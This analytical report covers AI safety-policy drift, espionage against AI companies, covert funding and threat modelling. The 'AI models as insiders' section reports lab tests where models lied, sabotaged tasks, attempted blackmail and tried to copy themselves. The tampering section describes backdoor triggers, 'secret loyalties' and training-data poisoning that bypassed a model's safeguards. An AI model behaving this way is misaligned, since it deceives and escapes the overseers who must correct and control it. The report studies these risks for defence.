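Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic made a large change on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It kept its existing protections but moved the more demanding ones into recommendations for the industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. One of these recommendations is security strong enough to stop a hostile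 state from stealing a model.

Anthropic's argument has three steps:

1. The risk to society depends on what all AI developers do.
2. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
3. The developer that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models or influence the rest of the industry.

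In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. Williams and Freund mention a further reason: a company that must pause if it crosses a threshold has an incentive not to admit crossing it.

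The argument for not pausing alone depends on rivals ignoring the pause. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Every company in the race can also make the same argument, including the one with the weakest protections, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic responds by asking for binding rules and promising to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor close to such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet match. Neither condition is met in a close race where one rival is careless.

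Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a harsher reaction among outsiders, many of whom thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and companies make commitments in advance for the same reason.

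Anthropic announced the new policy on the day that Hegseth gave it his ultimatum over military use. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, found no clear link between the two. There probably wasn't one, because Anthropic published the policy with a full risk report and a list of safety goals, which it could not have written in a day. The restrictions that Hegseth wanted to remove were not in this policy, and Anthropic kept them despite a heavy penalty from the Pentagon. Keeping them counts against a simple theory of mission drift, in which organisations first drop the commitments that hurt them most, unless falling behind in the AI race would have hurt Anthropic even more than the penalty. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggested that the company changed the policy more for safety than for competition. He said that Anthropic would not help anyone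 by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

On the three questions from the first section, the February change went against an explicit pledge and probably would not have happened without competition. But Anthropic's board had to approve it, and the company published its reasons with the new text, so it was an open loosening rather than a compromise. The 2024 footnote is harder to defend, because people kept relying on a promise that had become much weaker. OpenAI's January 2024 change was the least open of the three, though the only pressure behind it seems to have been the company's own wish for more customers.

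### Evidence against one-way drift

Companies sometimes make costly decisions in favour of safety, so drift does not run in only one direction. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

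OpenAI gave up some revenue and time, though it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case is a weak test of its commitment to safety because customers also don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions. A stronger test would be a model that sold well and worried only the safety staff.

In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

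TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a sceptical software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, so part of the announcement was not new. The products it sold that autumn came out on time. But the developer believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

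Anthropic's policy did not oblige it to delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A voluntary delay is good evidence of what the present managers want, but it does not bind their successors, which the dropped commitment was supposed to do.

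Anthropic made another decision in November that a drifting company might have avoided. It declared in a securities filing on the 10th that it had met the safety threshold for AI-accelerated research, which it had defined as a doubling in the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. Eight days later it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

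Outside evaluators may have helped. The nonprofit METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the declaration, called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the report's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

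The February rewrite had also greatly reduced what Anthropic must do after making the declaration. The company now has to keep fuller records of its AI development, search them for security threats, examine its models' behaviour more systematically and publish the results. It does not have to pause, or to reach the level of security that it recommends to the industry. This supports Anthropic's claim that a company will be more honest about a threshold when the consequences are lighter. But, as critics feared, the company can now announce that it has passed a serious warning point and carry on. The declaration was also hard to find, and Zinner saw no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

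Anyone can support either side by choosing examples. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin lists Anthropic's retreats, such as the dropped pause and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replies by citing the company's sacrifices, including the delayed release of its Mythos model and the fight with the Pentagon. A fair estimate of p and r would need a complete record of the decisions affecting each commitment, including the many times a manager refused a proposed exception.

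### What staff resistance has achieved

Google wrote its weapons pledge because its employees protested. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was helping Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles, which included the pledge. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

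The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven, so the protest changed Google's actions much more than the military's. Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. Some employees objected when the company dropped it in 2025, but no protest on the scale of 2018 followed. By May 2026 Google was one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers on classified networks.

By 2024, managers had become less tolerant of protest. Google dismissed about 50 people that April after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft also dismissed some protesters, but in September 2025 it cut off certain services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its staff had campaigned for months, although the company credited the Guardian's reporting with prompting its review. Employees seem to do better when journalists can show that a customer is breaking the company's published terms, because managers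 can then act without appearing to give in to staff.

In early 2026, staff objections at OpenAI helped tighten the wording on surveillance within three days of the company's Pentagon deal. Two years earlier, after press reports, OpenAI had released former employees from agreements that forbade them to criticise the company. Both demands were narrow and were met quickly.

Resignations are harder to assess. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* mentions that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic earlier in 2026, reportedly in part because of changes to its safety policy. This account is second-hand, and the company went ahead with the new policy. A resignation can speed up drift by removing someone who would have objected to the next change.

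Amodei describes how recruits can quietly influence policy at the companies they turn down. He asks those who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the other companies why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This works only while candidates care about the practice and have several offers. Staff don't always favour restraint. For example, OpenAI's employees helped to defeat its nonprofit board in 2023.

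### What slows drift

A commitment with a date or a number in it can fail visibly. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, which it could measure because its policy required tests every three months. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but outsiders could see the change and argue about it, which they could not have done if the policy had only promised to test "regularly".

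Exceptions need dates even more than commitments do. In the model above, a commitment lasts an average of 25 decisions before someone loosens it, then stays loose for 100 more. If every exception lapsed after ten decisions unless somebody argued for it again, and nobody did, the commitment would be loose 29% of the time instead of 80%. Managers could still make exceptions in a hurry, but to keep them they would have to defend them later, when the urgency had passed.

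Publishing changes lets outsiders object while a decision is still recent. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by the day it takes effect. The policy reached its ninth version, numbered 3.4, in July 2026. Anthropic also provides copies with the changes marked for several minor revisions, but lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. Since January 2026 a Californian law has required the largest developers to publish any material change to their frameworks for catastrophic risk, with a justification, within 30 days. The law would not have covered OpenAI's change of 2024 or Google's of 2025, because those concerned permitted uses. Anthropic keeps a separate document to satisfy such laws, which Calvin criticises as weaker than its voluntary policy.

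Even a perfect record of changes to a commitment's wording misses drift in what the organisation does. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for a much smaller amount. The wording of the promise had not changed, so comparing versions would not have revealed the shortfall, but a yearly figure for the computing power delivered would have.

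The last protection is to name the people who must approve an exception. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approve the reports the company uses to decide whether to train or release models. If a decision rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust that elects most of its directors must also agree. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* names the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. He has the authority to refuse, but he also owns a large stake in the company. The trust's members have no such stake, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports and to request reviews.

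In the summer of 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the space shuttle's booster rockets at NASA, placed a formal constraint on further launches because the boosters' seals had been damaged. He also had the authority to waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row and again for Challenger's final launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who cleared that launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers. If each waiver had needed a signature from one of them, they would have had seven chances to ask about the seals before Challenger flew.

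## Spies, coercion and covert funding compared with the slower pathways

Lawrence Mulloy waived the shuttle's launch constraint without any enemy asking him to, but some people set out to exploit a project. Spies copy its work, blackmailers threaten its staff, and intelligence services have paid for research or bought companies under other names. Because they work in secret, any count of them includes only those who were caught.

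### Americans who spied, 1947 to 2015

The best public count of Americans who have spied comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre that has collected cases since the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 of these people. Herbig defined espionage broadly, to include leaks to the press, undeclared work for a foreign government, breaches of export controls and the theft of trade secrets for another state.

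Of the 207 whose route into spying is known, 120 (58%) volunteered and 87 (42%) were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. A foreign service made the first approach in just over a quarter of the 207 cases. Volunteers most often began by contacting an embassy.

PERSEREC's coders also judged each person's strongest motive.

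| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Anger at an employer or similar grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Wish to please somebody | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

The motives were judged from published sources, and Herbig warns that spies describe their motives generously once they are caught. The coders would have to be badly wrong to change the result for coercion, which was the strongest motive for five people and played some part for another six. The five all began spying before 1980. Herbig explains that the usual threats were to harm relatives behind the Iron Curtain or to expose somebody as gay, and that both became much less effective after the Cold War.

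Coercion may be more common in AI companies than these figures suggest, because the database covers only American citizens. A foreign employee whose parents live under an authoritarian government is easier to threaten, and since 2017 Chinese law has required citizens to support state intelligence work. But this law is not evidence that any particular employee has been pressured, and suspicion can also do harm. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist, over unproven allegations of communist ties, and he went on to build China's missile programme.

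Spying can closely resemble ordinary paid work, as one of Herbig's cases shows. James Fondren, a retired air force officer, set up a consultancy whose only client was a friend, Tai Shen Kuo. Between 1997 and 2008 Fondren wrote 30 papers on Asian affairs for Kuo, who paid $800 to $1,500 for each and passed them to a Chinese official. In 2001 Fondren took a job with the US military's Pacific Command and regained his top secret clearance. Prosecutors said the papers were thinly disguised versions of classified reports. Kuo told another of his sources, a Pentagon weapons analyst, that the information was going to Taiwan.

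### The spies in the Manhattan Project

Soviet spying on the wartime atomic bomb project is the closest precedent for espionage against a strategically important research programme. The spies mostly acted from ideology. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled the Nazis, was a communist. So was Ted Hall, who was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, and who later said he had worried about an American monopoly on the bomb. Fuchs eventually accepted money, but said he took it to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that Soviet intelligence used payments to bind its sources.

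Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees are known to have spied, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using an American design it had received from two separate spies. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that Soviet scientists would have needed another two or three years without the stolen material. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), is less sure that it saved much time, because the Soviets distrusted what their spies sent and checked it laboriously, though it did remove a lot of uncertainty.

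The Manhattan Project's security staff focused partly on the wrong threats. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) describes how the project's director, General Leslie Groves, worried that Congress would discover the enormous budget and cut off funding. Secrecy kept out the politicians, the Germans and the Japanese, but not the Soviet Union, an ally whose sympathisers already worked on the project. The army and the FBI also divided the hunt for spies and cooperated badly.

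### Thefts from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that from May 2022 he spent almost a year copying confidential files to a personal account, more than 1,000 of them according to the second indictment. The files described the chips, networking and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. During this time he discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document saying that the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. While Ding was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

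In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, officials said he had stolen the material for the benefit of China. Seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

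Chhabria had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But nothing at the trial indicated that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). Timing may also have mattered, because Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for technology talent late in 2023, months after the period the judge's ruling covered.

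On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network and that he is appealing. On the evidence so far, the best-documented theft from an AI company was a private business venture. Google lost some secrets, but the theft did not change what the company researched or sold.

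The other prominent case has not reached trial. On 9 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with intercepting conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found an encrypted recorder, hidden in toilet paper, behind a television in a room where executives met. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' allegations that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative, and that he had agreed but wanted to wait until his shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days after his arrest.

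Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including of at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting. They also say he searched for details of OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and was in touch with the Saudi communications minister. He had hosted a round table that the minister attended, so the contact alone proves little. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. The charge carries up to five years in prison. In October, National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* noted that the authorities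 had not publicly established any foreign government's involvement.

These cases are too few to give a useful base rate for AI companies. In a third case, from February 2026, prosecutors charged three Iranian engineers with stealing secrets from Google and other companies, but the secrets concerned processors for mobile devices (San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*). xAI is suing a former engineer who, it says, took secrets about its Grok chatbot before joining a competitor. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* puts the number of federal trade secret cases at about 1,500 in 2025, up 20% in a year. That figure covers every industry, and because it counts lawsuits, it may have risen because companies have become more willing to sue.

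### AI models as insiders

So far, "insider" has meant a person with authorised access who uses it against the project. American security officials also count people who do harm "unwittingly", for example through carelessness. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose widening the definition further to include AI models. The American military has put models on classified networks, where they can read files, use tools and deal with cleared staff. In laboratory tests, models have lied, sabotaged tasks, tried to blackmail their supposed employers and attempted to copy themselves elsewhere. But most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person", so nobody has to vet or monitor a model as they would an analyst.

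Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in contrived tests does not show how a model will behave in use. They recommend testing each model in conditions like those of its job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if testing and monitoring both fail. This is sensible advice even if their claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from humans goes too far. An agency can put a model through thousands of trials before giving it access, which it can't do with a job applicant. But if the agency overlooks a fault, every copy of the model will have it.

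A model that misbehaves by accident serves no outside interest. It would become a spy's instrument only if somebody had planted the behaviour.

### Tampering with models

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into two types. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work. Subversion leaves it working but makes it serve the attacker, to one of three degrees. The model may have a general political slant, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. It may behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, which is already technically possible. Or it may have a "secret loyalty" and pursue the attacker's aims on its own initiative in many situations, which Banerjee and Aarne thought models could not yet do.

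There is some evidence that outsiders can compromise a model by planting text in its training data. In 2025 a security researcher working alone planted text in public code that later entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then bypass its safeguards. Laboratory work also suggests that the number of planted documents an attacker needs stays small and roughly constant as models grow, so a company can't rely on the size of its training data to dilute them.

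Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering gets less attention than theft or breakdowns. Companies lose customers as soon as a service fails, so they have good reason to prevent outages. RAND researchers have drawn up detailed defences against theft, but nobody has done the same for tampering, and its victims may never notice it. The main recommended defences against tampering are to control who can change training systems, record where data came from, test finished models for hidden behaviour and monitor them in use.

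The threat is still mostly a forecast. The most alarming passage in *AI Integrity* describes a fictional Chinese operation in 2028, and Banerjee and Aarne accept that states currently have little reason to sabotage AI models. They think this will change as armies come to depend on the models.

An insider can act more quickly, as a Chinese case suggests. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He was reportedly angry about how the company allocated its computing power. No foreign state was involved, and his alleged motive would fall under grievances in Herbig's table.

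### When intelligence services bought, paid and ordered

Buying a company gives an intelligence agency an easy way to tamper with its products. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought it for $5.75 million with the help of a Liechtenstein law firm that hid their identities. The Washington Post and two broadcasters, ZDF and SRF, reported this in 2020 from the agencies' secret histories. American codebreakers helped design machines whose encryption they could break, and foreign governments bought them. Only a few managers knew who owned the company. Engineers sometimes noticed weaknesses, and in 1977 the company dismissed one who had fixed them for a Syrian customer. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

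The covert weakening of Crypto AG's products was a great success for Washington and a betrayal of the company's customers. It meets the definition of capture better than anything in the AI industry does, because Crypto AG existed to sell secure communications, would not have weakened them without its owners' influence, and nearly everyone who worked there was deceived. The Soviet Union and China were never customers because they suspected the company's Western ties.

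A customer can achieve something similar with one contract. In December 2013 Joseph Menn reported for Reuters that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a certain random number generator the default in a toolkit that other companies built into their products. Encryption depends on numbers that nobody can predict, but whoever chose this generator's constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007, but RSA kept the default until September 2013, when press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents led NIST, the standards agency, to advise against the generator.

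RSA denied that it had ever made a contract with the intention of weakening its products, and the denial may well be true. According to Menn's sources, business managers handled the deal rather than technical experts, and to them the NSA would have looked like a long-standing customer asking for a particular feature. The $10 million was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. The NSA reportedly went on to cite the generator's early use in government when it persuaded NIST to approve it as a standard. So a modest contract changed a product and helped to change a public standard, though most of the people involved were probably doing their jobs honestly.

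Covert funding is the oldest of these methods and most resembles the ordinary business of a research institute. In February 1967 the magazine Ramparts revealed that the CIA had been secretly funding the National Student Association, America's main student organisation, through charitable foundations since the early 1950s. A few of the association's officers knew and had signed secrecy agreements. Ramparts learned of the funding from Michael Wood, a fundraiser in whom the association's president had confided.

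In 1976 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, reported how often the CIA had secretly funded grants through foundations. It left out the three largest foundations, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, and examined about 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 other foundations had made between 1963 and 1966. The CIA had wholly or partly funded at least 108 of these grants, or about 15%, including nearly half of those for international activities and more than a third of those in the physical, life and social sciences. The committee quoted a CIA study that recommended genuine foundations as the best cover, because they reassured an organisation's own members that its income was respectable. The agency also created its own foundations. One, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, gave grants to psychologists and doctors, many of whom did not know the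 money came from the CIA.

Historians disagree about how much the CIA's money changed. Thomas Braden, who had run the programme, wrote in 1967 that the agency did not require the groups it paid to support every American policy. Hugh Wilford, in *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008), found that many recipients pursued their own aims and sometimes frustrated their sponsors. The CIA mostly chose people who already opposed communism, much as a company can fund researchers who already like its products. But a funder who keeps sympathetic groups running still changes which views the public hears, and the recipients' members couldn't object to a sponsor they didn't know about.

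In March 1967 President Johnson accepted a ban on secret federal support for American educational and private voluntary organisations, but it did not cover individuals. In 1976 the Church Committee found that the CIA was using several hundred academics at more than 100 American colleges and related institutes, and that at most of these places nobody except the academics involved knew. Whether any AI institute has a secret funder today is unknown. Its accounts would probably not reveal one, because the money would appear under the name of a foundation or a customer.

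### The pathways side by side

The table sets the covert methods beside funding pressure, contracts and drift. It describes typical cases.

| | Theft by an insider | Tampering | Coercion of staff | Covert funding or ownership | Open funding and contracts | Organisational drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the actor gains | A copy of the work | A system that fails or obeys the attacker | Whatever the victim can reach | Say over the agenda or product | Work that suits the funder or buyer | Savings or sales; often there is no outside actor |
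| Speed | Days to months | Months, then hidden until needed | Weeks to years | Years | Months to years | Years |
| Legality | Criminal | Criminal | Criminal | Depends on whose law applies | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Visibility | Low until somebody checks the logs | Very low | Very low, as the victim hides it too | Very low | Fairly high | Visible to anyone who compares dates |
| People who must cooperate | One | None to a few | One, unwillingly | A few managers | The leadership | Most of the organisation, without a plan |
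| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a copy | Possible, if somebody finds it | Possible, if the victim reports it | Possible, though trust returns slowly | Possible with other money | Possible, but somebody must start it |
| Usual defence | Limits on access, logs, searches | Data records, model tests, monitoring | Confidential reporting and help | Checks on who stands behind the money | Reserves, several funders, published terms | Expiry dates, named approvers |

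Open pressure can be much faster than the table shows. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. Some covert operations also fall under several columns at once, as when the CIA bought Crypto AG to tamper with its machines.

The covert and open methods differ most in how many people must cooperate. Suppose each employee with access to a company's secrets has a one in a thousand chance of being a spy, roughly the upper limit for the Manhattan Project. By the formula used above for repeated decisions, the chance that the company has at least one spy is 10% with 100 such employees and 63% with 1,000. Compartmentalisation lowers this chance by reducing the number of people with access. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only a guide, because few governments now have as many admirers among scientists as the Soviet Union did, and many Manhattan Project workers never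 saw anything secret.

Openly redirecting a project requires its leaders to go along with the change, and many staff will hear about it. Any of them can object or talk to a journalist, as a few did at the Turing Institute and Google. This protects the project only while staff recognise the change as a departure. Drift avoids their scrutiny because each step looks normal, and covert funding avoids it by hiding who asked for the step.

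### How much the public record misses

The strongest argument for worrying more about spies is that the record understates them. Herbig says there are undoubtedly more cases that have not been discovered or made public. Her encouraging results depend partly on these missing cases. Among people who began spying before 1980, 37% continued for at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began after 1989. Herbig takes this fall as good news for counterintelligence, but her data end in 2015, so someone who began in 2008 and was still undetected would not appear in them. We would therefore expect to see fewer long careers among recent spies even if detection had not improved.

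The same problem is worse in AI, because the companies have held secrets of great strategic value for only a few years. If each spy has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, about two thirds of those who started four years ago are still undiscovered. That rate is invented, but past operations stayed secret long enough to make it plausible. The CIA funded student groups for about fifteen years before Ramparts exposed it, and its ownership of Crypto AG stayed secret for fifty years.

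One successful theft can also matter more than many small concessions. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better techniques halve the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who took two years' worth of unpublished techniques could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power. That would help a poorly equipped rival a great deal, though only until the techniques became common knowledge. Some of what makes a laboratory good, such as its researchers' sense of which experiments are worth trying, is hard to copy in a file. A bugged meeting might reveal some of it, but rivals more often get it lawfully, by hiring the researchers.

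The argument for worrying more about slow redirection starts with the documented cases. Within two years, the Turing Institute made defence its priority after a minister threatened its funding, and NIST dropped fairness from its consortium's agreements. The public evidence of covert action against AI projects in the same period is mostly of thefts and alleged thefts, and the clearest of these was committed for private gain. A project can also keep its purpose after a theft, as Google did after Ding's.

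Neither count comes from a fair sample. Journalists can obtain a minister's letter or compare two versions of a policy in an afternoon, so open pressure is over-represented among publicly known cases. Much of that pressure was lawful and some of it was legitimate, so counting an elected government's change of priorities and a bugged conference room as one case each would measure very little.

Some writers on online forums about AI risk go further and argue that almost everyone underestimates intelligence agencies. The agencies have large budgets and decades of practice, and their best operations stay secret for a generation. These writers reason that a technology governments consider decisive must attract the agencies, so people who run AI projects should assume that agencies already have sources inside and perhaps some influence over the projects' decisions.

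Critics object that this argument treats a lack of evidence as a sign of skill, so nothing could count against it. In one exchange about the lessons of atomic espionage, a sceptic also doubted that preventing spying should be a priority, arguing that allies spy on one another all the time and that simple models of an AI race leave out most of what governments and companies might do. The defender replied that such sweeping scepticism would rule out any forecast, and that finding an unsuspected spy in a sensitive post does make rivals more hostile.

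The forum writers are right about theft, which has a long history and an obvious incentive. Their claim about influence needs separate evidence, and the known cases suggest that covert influence is hard to sustain. Wood exposed the student association's secret soon after learning it, cryptographers described the flaw in RSA's generator three years after the company adopted it, and OpenAI's staff found the recorder two days after they think somebody planted it. But these are only the operations that failed. The CIA controlled Crypto AG for decades, though it owned the whole business and customers couldn't inspect the ciphers.

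Secret funding also gives the funder influence in the same way as open funding, because the recipient depends on the money. The CIA's foundations had power over the student association because it needed their money, and it would have needed the money just as much from genuine funders. An institute with five independent funders can survive losing one, whether that funder turns out to be a front or changes its mind. Checking the ultimate source of a grant would catch some fronts, but it would probably have missed many of the CIA's, since the agency preferred to pass its money through real foundations.

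## How to build a realistic threat model

Few AI projects can defend themselves fully against thieves, funders, customers and their own bad habits, so they have to decide which dangers need the most attention. A threat model is a structured account of what a project must protect, from whom or what, how harm could happen, and how likely each pathway is. If security staff write it alone, it will probably cover theft but leave out the pressure to get grants renewed.

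The seven steps below follow one invented case, and all its figures, including the probabilities, are illustrative. A nonprofit with 40 staff tests AI models and publishes the results. It spends $8 million a year. A foundation supplies 60% of that, a government ministry pays 25% under a contract to test models for public bodies, and small grants cover the rest. An AI developer whose models the nonprofit evaluates also gives it free access to them, including unreleased ones. The trustees write their threat model in January 2027. The foundation's grant ends in fourteen months, finding another large funder would take about fifteen, and the reserves would last five months.

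### 1. Name what must be protected

The nonprofit's main asset is that people believe its reports, which a list of servers and files would miss. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards in complex systems, begins with losses, meaning outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. In a car example, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes injuries and damage, but also an unfinished journey and a dissatisfied customer.

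The trustees write down three losses:

- The nonprofit publishes a finding that its evidence does not support, or buries one that it does.
- It stops testing something that its charter promises to test, and nobody accountable has openly decided this.
- Confidential material gets out, such as results on unreleased models or security flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

Two people reviewing the same year should be able to agree on whether each loss happened. "Loss of independence" is too vague for that. The trustees then price each loss by asking how much money the nonprofit would give up to avoid it.

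They also have to decide whose losses count. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that when a model is stolen, its developer may lose some intellectual property, but society may lose much more because the model could then spread without control. They analyse only the developer's losses, to keep the problem manageable. The nonprofit also starts with its own losses, but that choice will affect the ranking in step 5.

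### 2. List the actors, and the pressures that have no actor

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers |
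| 3 | Ten professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled staff |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The top operations of the most capable states |

The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class. Each score is for one attempt on an average technology company with basic security, so an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance than the score.

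The developer has given the 40-person charity access to unreleased models, so a state agency might target it even if the trustees think it is too small. RAND describes attackers who reached well-defended targets through weaker partners. Hackers got into the US government's personnel office, for example, with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. RAND also warns that a recruiter can lie about who he is and choose a story to suit the target. An evaluator who thinks AI is advancing too fast might give unpublished results to somebody posing as a campaigner.

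RAND's list is explicitly limited to theft, copying and imitation of weights. It includes grants and investments, but only as ways to force an organisation to give access. It leaves out funders who want a less critical report and evaluators who hope to work for the developer.

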